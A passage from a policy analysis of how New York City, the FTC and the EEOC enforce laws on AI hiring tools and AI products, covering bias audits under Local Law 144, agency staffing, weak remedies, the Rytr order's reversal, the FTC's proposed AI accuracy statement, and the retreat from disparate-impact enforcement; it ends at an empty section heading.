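Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider sees no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applies. If no audit can be found on an employer's website, the employer might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that falls outside the rule. It might also have hidden its audit deep in the website, or never have had one done. The researchers therefore did not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

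Of the 26 employers that replied to researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right, but whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer's recruiters give to the software's score, which the employer knows but researchers and job seekers don't. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

The 5% figure isn't a good estimate for New York employers in general, either. The sampling list included employers that the pilot study had found while collecting published audits, which probably raised the figure. But the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Employers that hire Cornell graduates also tend to offer professional jobs, and the use of screening software may differ for other kinds of jobs.

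### Why almost every published audit looked good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. If these audits were typical, hiring software would rarely fail the four-fifths rule.

In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, however, people working in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken its audit down before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups.

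These interviews don't establish a failure rate, and auditors have some commercial interest in people believing that tools need auditing. But selective posting is the most plausible explanation for such good results, because the law gives employers a strong reason to hide bad ones. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a low impact ratio on a public website as evidence, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than Local Law 144's fines. An employer that posts nothing risks only the fine, and only if DCWP finds out that it uses a covered tool.

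The law may still have had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That change made hiring fairer only if its recruiters are less biased than the tools, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure recruiters' bias.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit did not examine the behaviour of any hiring software.

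DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and in two years it received two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline, and posing as people with a complaint. The helpline routed only three of the twelve calls correctly, according to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. (Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits.)

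A better helpline would probably not have produced many more complaints. DCWP asks people who complain for the tool's name and type. Applicants who never received a notice are unlikely to know there was a tool, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the hardest to complain about.

DCWP also carried out one review on its own initiative, covering 32 companies, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and some companies may have accounted for more than one, but a few borderline judgements can't explain so large a difference.

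DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the Comptroller's explanation. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it. It also didn't consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to provide technical help.

All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. These employers had at least acted as if the law applied to them. The review left out companies that had posted nothing, so neither the agency's figure nor the Comptroller's measures how common violations are across the city.

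### The agency's reply

DCWP answered that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because two complaints and a review of companies that had posted their audits could hardly have revealed widespread non-compliance.

The point about resources is more convincing. Six months earlier, the agency's then commissioner had also told the City Council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the job. She described its method as "an education-first approach". But a lack of resources doesn't explain why staff didn't use a workbook they already had.

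DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints properly, consult the city's technologists, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

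The changes DCWP refused matter more than the ones it accepted. The accepted changes should help it handle complaints and read posted audits more carefully, but they will do little to help it find employers that use a covered tool without disclosing it.

### What changed in 2026

DCWP became much more aggressive in 2026 under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

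There is little public sign that DCWP is enforcing Local Law 144, and no fine or lawsuit over an unaudited hiring tool appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. In its 2026 budget testimony, DCWP instead cited $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay and a $1.5 million settlement with fast-food franchisees over work schedules. Its campaign for job seekers that February was about employment agencies that charge unlawful fees. In October, it proposed a rule that would let customers talk to a person rather than a chatbot (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

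The agency may be investigating employers privately, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But DCWP's public page for reporting violations, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, looked neglected in August 2026. It still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, and the latest events it listed were from May 2023.

A City Council bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to take complaints and recommend enforcement. The office could help people who already suspect that software rejected them unlawfully.

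### Would cheaper audits have helped?

Anyone can read a posted audit in a few minutes at almost no cost, but DCWP still missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found. So cheap evidence doesn't guarantee that an agency will detect violations. Someone also has to know what a faulty audit looks like and take the time to check.

But careful reading of the posted audits would still have missed the employers that posted none. Suppose 1,000 employers use covered tools, 50 post audits, and 25 of those audits break the rules. There are 975 violators, counting the 950 employers that posted nothing. An agency that reads every posted audit perfectly will catch 25 of them, or less than 3%.

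A cheaper bias test wouldn't solve this. It might persuade some employers to get an audit, but those worried about lawsuits would still have a reason to keep the results private. Even an accurate test can't show which employers use a hiring tool or how much weight they give its scores.

Changing the definition would be more useful. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest requiring employers to file audits in a standard format in one public repository. Investigators could then check whether a company uses such a system instead of arguing about how its recruiters reach decisions.

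Newer state laws have only partly followed this approach. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. That test is broader than New York's but still depends on what happens inside the company, and the law requires notices instead of bias audits. Illinois has gone further, and since January 2026 has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to disclose its use, but it has postponed the detailed rules on how to disclose it.

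New York might have been able to find at least some of the silent employers without a new definition. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives DCWP no power to look for violations, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that DCWP could look for them. The auditors searched EEOC cases and FTC complaints for leads. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. DCWP could use them to learn what software a company uses and how its recruiters use the scores, but it would need enough staff to follow up on the answers.

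## Do agencies lack the means to find and prove violations?

New York's regulator said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Larger agencies could offer a similar defence for their record on AI products, and much of it would be true. They also depend on complaints, from people who often can't tell that anything went wrong. The main US agencies have lost staff, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. Cheap tests of how products behave would help agencies find violations, especially in products that anyone can buy. They would help much less with the staff shortage and do almost nothing about the limits on fines.

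### Harm that its victims can't see

Reports from consumers help start many of the FTC's investigations, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The EEOC depends on complaints even more. Each of its five commissioners can open an investigation without a worker's complaint, but they did so only three times in 2021 and 29 times in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Busting Companies for AI Bias in Hiring Is Tough Task for EEOC*. The demographic forms that employers file with the EEOC cover current employees, but not hiring numbers or the use of AI.

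Complaints work well enough against someone selling worthless online shops, because the buyers notice that their money is gone, but they work badly for hiring software. Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, said in 2023 that people denied jobs may "have no idea" automation was responsible, TechTarget reported. Her investigators were learning to look for clues, such as a rejection sent at 2 a.m. or five minutes after the application. Such timing suggests that software made the decision, but not that the software was biased.

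Even an applicant who knows about the software can't tell whether it discriminated against her. The screener in the earlier example passes 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. It rejects 600 women, but would have rejected 500 if it had passed women at the same rate as men. So about 100 of those 600 women, or one in six, lost out because of the disparity, and a rejected woman can't tell whether she is one of them.

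The lawyers suing Workday face the same problem. They planned to reach other affected applicants through Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Google and X, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Many of those people presumably don't know that Workday's software assessed them.

Buyers can miss violations too. Someone who pays for a detector of AI-written text usually doesn't know who wrote the text, so they may not notice when the detector is wrong. A cheap test on texts of known origin reveals these errors without a customer having to complain first. The same approach works for a chatbot or a talking toy.

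Hiring software is harder to test from outside. A tester can send an employer two applications that differ in one trait, as the rejected iTutorGroup applicant did. Two were enough to expose a fixed age rule, but detecting a statistical bias would take many more. The replies would also reflect the recruiters' choices as well as the software's scores, and the tester would have to decide which employers to try.

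Once the EEOC has chosen an employer to investigate, it can do better by demanding the real hiring data. In December 2025 a court ordered the supermarket chain Vallarta to hand over data for an investigation into whether it excluded non-Hispanic applicants, according to the EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). That case wasn't about AI, but the same kind of data would show how an AI screener had treated every applicant. The main thing the agency lacks is a reason to investigate one employer rather than another.

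Telling applicants about the software would help with that. In a proposed class action against Eightfold, which sells an AI hiring platform, the plaintiffs complain that applicants can't see, correct or dispute the information it uses to evaluate them. According to Built In, the case could decide whether such platforms must follow the same rules as background checks. If they must, employers would have to warn applicants before rejecting them based on an Eightfold report. More people would then know they had something to complain about, though they still wouldn't know how the software had treated anyone else.

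### Too few people

The two main federal agencies bring very few cases compared with the number of complaints they receive. These figures come from their budget requests.

| | FTC, consumer protection | EEOC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff planned for fiscal 2026 | 583 | 1,803 |
| Reports or charges received, fiscal 2025 | more than 9.2 million | 88,201 |
| New complaints or lawsuits filed, fiscal 2025 | 49 | 94 |

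The FTC brought one case for roughly every 190,000 reports, and the EEOC filed one lawsuit for about every 940 charges. These ratios exaggerate the neglect because thousands of people may report the same scam, many charges have no merit, and the EEOC resolved 7,929 charges through mediation that year. But they give an idea of how many new cases of any kind these agencies could take on.

The 583 FTC staff include 69 people who work on advertising and 71 who work on privacy. Even these numbers are probably too high, because the plan assumed a budget of $425.7 million and a total of 1,183 staff. Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 staff, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026).

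The FTC shrank in fiscal 2025, according to its acting inspector general's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (Gould, 2026). About 250 employees left, nearly double the usual number, after the agency offered incentives to resign. It hired three lawyers between the change of administration in January 2025 and the end of that September. It has since begun hiring again and planned to recruit seven statisticians, who could help interpret tests.

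The EEOC expected to have 11% fewer staff in fiscal 2026 than the year before. It also lacked enough commissioners to approve its larger lawsuits from January to November 2025. In April 2026, House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by 12.8%, while the White House asked for an increase (Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026)).

State civil rights agencies don't have the capacity to take over. Maryland's agency has 49 regular positions and a $7.4 million budget for fiscal 2027, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026), and it handles housing as well as employment. Nationwide, the state and local agencies that share the EEOC's work had almost 64,000 charges pending at the end of fiscal 2025. The EEOC expects them to resolve about 33,000 in 2026, so the backlog is nearly two years'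 work.

These shortages are real, but the recent cuts can't explain why cases about the behaviour of AI products were already rare before them. The FTC's budget grew by nearly 40% between fiscal 2020 and 2023, which paid for about 175 new employees. With the extra staff, the agency brought only two cases based on what an AI product did, Rite Aid and Rytr. It has brought even fewer since the cuts.

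A cheap test would save more staff time if testing makes up a large share of the work on a case. Suppose a typical case takes 2,000 hours, including 100 spent finding out how the product behaves. Eliminating those 100 hours would let a team that brings 20 cases a year bring 21. If testing took half the hours, eliminating it would let the same team bring 40. Discrimination cases would probably gain more than advertising cases, since they often need statisticians and large amounts of data. Gould's office has listed the unpredictable cost of expert witnesses among the FTC's problems since 2018. A standard test might reduce that cost, though someone would still have to defend the results in court.

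Better detection would also add to the cases waiting for a lawyer. If 2,000 of 10,000 AI products broke consumer law and testing identified them all, the FTC could devote all 49 of its usual cases to them and still reach fewer than 2.5% in a year. For the rest, it would have to rely on measures that take less work, such as warning letters, or on other enforcers.

### What agencies say they are missing

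Agencies mostly say they are held back by a lack of money, lawyers and general expertise. New York's commissioner told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission said in 2024 that its core budget, frozen at £17.1 million since 2016, limited how far it could respond to AI.

Gould lists four main challenges for the FTC: managing resources, legal threats to its powers, scams, and the security of its own computer systems. None is about testing AI products. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency needed a bigger budget to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The EEOC warns of being "technologically outmatched", but by law firms that use AI to search through documents.

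This is some evidence against the idea that a missing test is the main obstacle. It isn't conclusive, because an agency that seldom tries to examine how AI products behave may not notice that it lacks the tools to do so.

Agencies may also lack people who would notice violations. The FTC had just nine technologists in 2021, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. It set up a separate Office of Technology in 2023, and that office was among those affected when the agency dismissed about a dozen people in early 2025 (Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025)). The office still existed that December, under an acting head. Around 20 technologists at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost their jobs, Feiner reported in *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted*.

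The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, has its own vehicle test centre. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, through a software update. Four months later the agency opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, citing further crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Without those tests it would have had to rely more on crash reports and Tesla's account of the update.

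This agency can also order recalls and requires companies to report certain crashes, so its results aren't due to the test centre alone. An agency doesn't always need its own laboratory, either. In the Workado case, the FTC attributes the 53% accuracy figure to "independent testing".

The EEOC is asking for more technical capacity. Its 2027 request includes a 15.6% increase for technology, partly to expand data analytics and large-scale reviews of employers' practices, according to CWC's *EEOC Budget Request Points To Bigger, Data-Driven Enforcement* (2026). The request also says that its planned cases over diversity programmes will often need expert witnesses and large-scale selection data. An investigation of a biased CV screener would need much the same things. So the agency may soon be better equipped to examine hiring software, but it intends to use the equipment on other cases. (Whether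 agencies are choosing not to enforce these laws is the subject of the next section.)

### Products that change before the case is over

Unlike a defective kettle, an AI product can change while investigators examine it. The company can update it overnight, and may do so several times before an agency reaches a decision.

The FTC's case against Intuit shows how long enforcement can take. The agency issued a complaint about advertisements for "free" tax software in March 2022, and a federal appeals court threw out the resulting order in March 2026. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began, and any chatbot on sale then would have changed substantially by the time the court ruled.

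Cheap tests would help agencies a lot in finding and proving violations if someone runs them early. In a hypothetical case, a company advertises its text detector as 98% accurate. In March a tester gives it 200 texts and it gets 106 right, or 53%. The company improves the detector in June, and in September it gets 196 right, or 98%. An investigator who first tests the product in September, after a complaint, finds nothing wrong. If someone saved the texts and answers from March, the agency has evidence that customers before June didn't get what the company advertised.

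Few agencies would pay for an expensive study of a product that nobody has complained about. With a cheap test, they could check hundreds of products every month and keep the results. They could also order a company to hand over older versions of its product and its own test records, but a company that never tested its product has no such records.

An agency that can prove what a product used to do may still be unable to act on it. The FTC can go straight to court for an injunction only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. As Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, the FTC can't use this route for conduct that has stopped. A company may therefore avoid an injunction by fixing its product or dropping the false claim before the FTC sues, which helps future customers but not past ones.

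### Two firms, each with half the information

The civil rights group Upturn pointed out in its *Comments on EEOC's Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* that employers may struggle to understand the CV screeners they buy. Developers may not know how each employer has set up the screeners. An agency that finds a disparity still has to work out which firm caused it.

Tests can help separate the developer's contribution to a disparity from the employer's. Suppose the screener passes 500 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women on its default settings, an impact ratio of 0.92. One employer adds a rule that marks down gaps in employment, and now 40% of the same men and 28% of the same women pass, a ratio of 0.70. Most of the disparity comes from the employer's rule. If the ratio had also been 0.70 on the default settings, the developer would bear more of the responsibility.

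This comparison requires access to both versions. Someone who can only submit applications to the employer sees the combined result, and can't tell whether the software, its settings or a recruiter produced it. An agency could get access by demanding it from both firms. It might then learn something about every employer that uses the default version from a single test, which would take far less work than investigating them one at a time.

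No test can settle who is legally responsible. The Workday case depends partly on whether a software vendor can count as the employers' agent, a question that would be just as hard if everyone agreed on the impact ratio.

### Remedies that are too weak

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 (Faegre Drinker, 2021). When it can't, the expected fine is zero however likely the company is to be caught, so better detection doesn't raise it.

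For decades the FTC partly made up for this by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, where judges ordered companies to return what they had taken. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a lower court ordered a payday-lending business to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held in 2021 that Section 13(b) allows only injunctions, not orders to pay money, which ended the practice.

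The FTC now has these main ways to get money from a company that has misled its customers about an AI product:

| Route | What the FTC needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sue in court for refunds over a broken rule | A specific rule that covers the conduct | No FTC rule deals specifically with claims about AI accuracy |
| Win an administrative case, then sue for refunds | Proof that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, and an estimate of customers' losses | Two sets of proceedings, and a new constitutional obstacle |
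| Seek a fine for ignoring an official notice | An earlier litigated decision against the practice, and proof that the company knew it was unlawful | Settlements don't count as litigated decisions |
| Seek a fine for breaking an order | An existing order against the same company | Useless for a first violation |

The constitutional obstacle is the March 2026 Intuit decision, in which the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the FTC can't decide deceptive-advertising cases in its own administrative system. The Department of Justice (2026) chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. It called the decision narrow and noted that the FTC can still take such cases to federal court. After *AMG*, however, the FTC can get refunds there only if the company has also broken a rule or another statute that allows them.

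The ruling may also affect companies based outside the Fifth Circuit's three states. According to the FTC's memo on its powers, a company can appeal an order in any circuit where it does business or used the disputed practice. An AI company that sells online to Texans could therefore probably appeal to the Fifth Circuit, wherever it is based.

The FTC can still recover large sums for consumers. In fiscal 2025 it obtained court orders for more than $1.8 billion in refunds and similar payments. Amazon alone agreed to refund $1.5 billion over its Prime subscriptions, and a statute on online subscriptions let the FTC seek that money directly. But the agency's 11 final administrative orders that year required payments of just over $8.1 million in total. The FTC has less power to obtain money from most companies that overstate the accuracy of their AI products than it had against Amazon.

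A test might make an existing power to fine more useful, though it can't create one. The FTC can send companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists practices the FTC has found unlawful in litigated cases. One of these notices covers product claims that lack proper evidence. A company that receives a notice and knowingly engages in a listed practice risks a fine of up to $53,088 per violation, the 2025 maximum in the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The government cancelled the inflation adjustment for 2026.

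The FTC could send an AI company this notice together with a test result that contradicts its advertising. If the company kept making the claim, it would struggle to plead ignorance. If a court then treated each of 1,000 sales as a separate violation and imposed the maximum fine for each, the total would be about $53 million. A firm that could comply for $250,000 would do so once its chance of paying that fine exceeded about 0.5%. Courts may well impose much less, but even a modest fine would give the company a reason it doesn't have now to care about detection.

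State attorneys general don't face the same limits. Cooley notes that they can ask courts for both refunds and civil penalties under state consumer laws, and Gould reports that the FTC already works with states when it can't get refunds itself. So evidence that an AI product falls short of its advertising may be more useful to a state than to the FTC, at least when the company has no earlier order against it.

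## Are agencies choosing, or being told, not to enforce?

In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose writing assistant made up details for customer reviews. A staff shortage can explain why an agency never opens a case, but not why it would undo one it had already won. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close almost every pending charge that rested only on disparate impact, whatever the evidence. Both agencies were carrying out White House policy, and no test of an AI product, however cheap, would have changed either decision.

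The argument that agencies lack the will to enforce is therefore strong for the US government since 2025, especially on disparate impact. It is much weaker for false advertising, which the FTC still pursues, and it can't explain why cases about the behaviour of AI products were already rare before 2025.

### The Action Plan and the Rytr order

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review every investigation begun under the previous administration and make sure that none relied on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). It also told the FTC to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, "where appropriate", seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. This second review covered more than a dozen finished cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement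 Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

The instruction didn't define an undue burden, and it went to an agency that presidents have not traditionally controlled. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the administration claims the power to fire commissioners at will. A commissioner who could be fired for disagreeing is less free to treat such an instruction as advice.

On 22 December 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. The order had banned Rytr from selling any AI service that writes customer reviews or testimonials, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency concluded that the facts in its own complaint didn't amount to a violation of Section 5, and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation because it brought consumers no benefit. Setting aside the order was the FTC's first action under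 the plan.

The legal reason has some force, because Rytr's tool could also help customers write honest reviews. The FTC had alleged that subscribers generated huge numbers of reviews, but that doesn't show that they posted them or that shoppers relied on them. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency shouldn't condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to Alston & Bird. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

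The FTC was probably both choosing and obeying. Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, had voted against the Rytr case in 2024, when he was in the minority, so the White House was telling him to reconsider a case he already thought was wrong. None of the three commissioners who had supported the case still had a vote.

### A new theory of deception

Eleven days before the Rytr decision, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which mainly targets state AI laws. He directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC published its proposed explanation in July 2026 as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

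In its proposal, the FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect, explicitly or by implication, that their systems will try to give the output that best serves the user's purpose. A company that secretly steers the output towards some other aim may therefore be deceiving consumers, though honest errors don't count as steering. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

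A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a disclosure in the small print is not enough. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the more it conflicts with what consumers reasonably expect.

The theory could have the odd result of putting hiring-software vendors at risk for acting on their own bias tests. Suppose a vendor tests its CV screener and finds an impact ratio of 0.70. To lower its risk under Colorado's AI law, the vendor adjusts the scores until the ratio reaches 0.85, and doesn't tell the employers that buy the tool. Colorado might welcome the change, but the FTC might call it deception, because the employers thought they were getting the software's best prediction of who would do the job well. A vendor that never tested for bias would have no reason to adjust the scores and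 so wouldn't face this risk.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) objects that bias itself makes output inaccurate. That is sometimes true. If the screener had been marking down applicants for career gaps that don't predict performance, removing that rule would make it fairer and more accurate. But if the vendor just added points to women's scores, the FTC's objection would be harder to dismiss, and the vendor might also be breaking Title VII.

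The FTC argues that Section 5 overrides any part of a state law that conflicts with it. It uses Colorado as its main example, even though the state had already repealed its original law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*) and adopted a revised one. EPIC replies in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress can override state AI laws, that Congress has repeatedly declined to do so, and that an agency can't do it with a policy statement. Even if a court accepted the FTC's reading, a company could often comply with both Section 5 and a state law by telling its customers what changes it had made. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC might respond that state laws obstruct federal policy by pushing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

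Other critics, including Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that accuracy makes sense as a standard for a medical classifier, where someone knows the right diagnosis, but is fuzzier for ranking job applicants and incoherent for a language model as a whole. Developers have to choose how a chatbot should behave before it is useful, so there is no unaltered version to compare it with. The three groups also ask readers to imagine the FTC ordering newspapers to carry a warning if they put ideology ahead of accuracy. TechFreedom (2026) similarly objects that the disclosures would be speech compelled by the government, in violation of the First Amendment.

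These arguments are good ones for a chatbot's account of a disputed historical event, but less convincing for a shopping assistant that secretly favours sellers who pay its developer. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, defends the proposal's treatment of cases like the second, arguing that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its objective differs materially from the one they expect. But he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual approach. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the FTC hasn't identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

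The comment period on the FTC's proposed statement closed on 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and the agency would still have to prove a violation in each case.

The proposal suggests that the FTC isn't simply leaving AI companies alone. It would commit the agency to finding violations that are harder to test for than a false accuracy figure. A tester can count a detector's mistakes from outside, but usually can't tell whether a slanted answer came from a deliberate decision, the training data or chance.

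### The retreat from disparate impact

The retreat from enforcement is much clearer in discrimination law. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of every statute and regulation to the extent it provides for disparate-impact liability. This is the main legal theory for challenging a biased algorithm whose maker didn't intend to discriminate, though the order isn't about AI.

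The EEOC followed with an internal memo on 15 September 2025. Staff had to close charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of that month and send the workers "right to sue" letters by 31 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) describes limited exceptions that needed the leadership's approval. WIND's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reported an EEOC spokesperson's statement that the agency still accepted all charges, but accepting a charge doesn't help the worker much if the agency then closes it without investigating.

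A worker who receives one of these letters has 90 days to sue. The same law still applies, but she needs a lawyer and no longer has an investigator who could demand the employer's hiring data before a lawsuit. One worker instead sued the EEOC in October 2025 for closing her charge, according to Seyfarth.

Other agencies have made similar changes:

| Law | Federal change | Can private people still sue over disparate impact? |
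|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | EEOC closed nearly all pending charges in September 2025 | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (lending) | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule of April 2026 and FTC statement of August 2026 recognise only intentional discrimination | Perhaps; courts haven't settled the question |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | FTC gave up discrimination claims of every kind in August 2026 | No; only the FTC enforces it |
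| Title VI (programmes with federal funding) | Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules in December 2025 | No |

The last two rows matter most because they cover claims that the federal government has given up and that nobody else can bring under the same law. State law may still fill some of the gap.

The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* describes a case in which the agency already had its evidence. In August 2024 it accused Asbury, a group of car dealers, of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. In July 2025 the commissioners unanimously dropped the discrimination count. They said they lacked evidence of intentional discrimination and could have continued only on a disparate-impact theory, which would have violated the executive order. The case did not involve AI, but the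 same policy would apply to a lender's biased underwriting model.

The FTC also distrusts the numbers bias audits produce. It lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" and criticises a common technique for guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses when no better data exist. It adds that companies may lack the statistical tools to find out whether they are breaking the law. A cheap standard test would address the lack of tools, but not the FTC's objections to the methods.

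Meanwhile, the EEOC is making disparities harder to see. According to Seyfarth, it has eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists. In July 2026 it also voted to stop requiring companies to report the demographics of their workforces, according to News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *EEOC Votes To End Workplace Diversity Reporting Rule* (2026). Both decisions would leave a later commission that wanted to resume these cases with fewer experts and less data.

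Some tests would still be useful to federal agencies. If a paired test shows that a screener gives the same CV a lower score under a woman's name, that points to disparate treatment, which the agencies say they still pursue. An impact ratio of 0.70 caused by a rule about career gaps doesn't point to disparate treatment. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, the employer could defend that rule by showing that it was rational or even just convenient for a valid business purpose.

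### The case for restraint

Some of this restraint is defensible. The FTC's theory that discrimination is an unfair practice under Section 5 was always legally weak. The statute names no protected groups and sets out no defence for a justified practice, and in 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected a near-identical theory from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The FTC's earlier leaders seem to have doubted the theory too. In August 2024 they included the claim in a settlement with one car dealer. The next day they left it out of a very similar complaint against Asbury, which had refused to settle.

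Losing a case can weaken an agency's ability to bring others. The FTC lost its main way of getting refunds when it lost *AMG*. Congress has also punished overreach. According to Techdirt, it cut back the FTC's powers after the agency proposed limits in 1978 on television advertisements for sugary food aimed at children. An agency that loses an ambitious AI case might find it harder to bring ordinary ones.

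A mistaken case can also push companies into bad decisions. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer could make the same mistake by reacting to a poor impact ratio before finding out what caused it.

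An agency that has to leave most violations alone can also reasonably start with plain fraud that has taken people's savings. Buyers of the AI-run online shops lost tens of millions of dollars, while nobody had measured any loss from Rytr's reviews. The argument is a little stronger for new technology, because banning a general-purpose tool may also affect many honest users.

None of this justifies what the EEOC did. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the law there was far more settled than under Section 5. The EEOC also closed the charges nearly nine months before the Office of Legal Counsel published its argument that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional. Limited resources might have justified investigating only the strongest charges, but the EEOC closed almost all the charges because they relied on disparate impact.

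### What a lack of will doesn't explain

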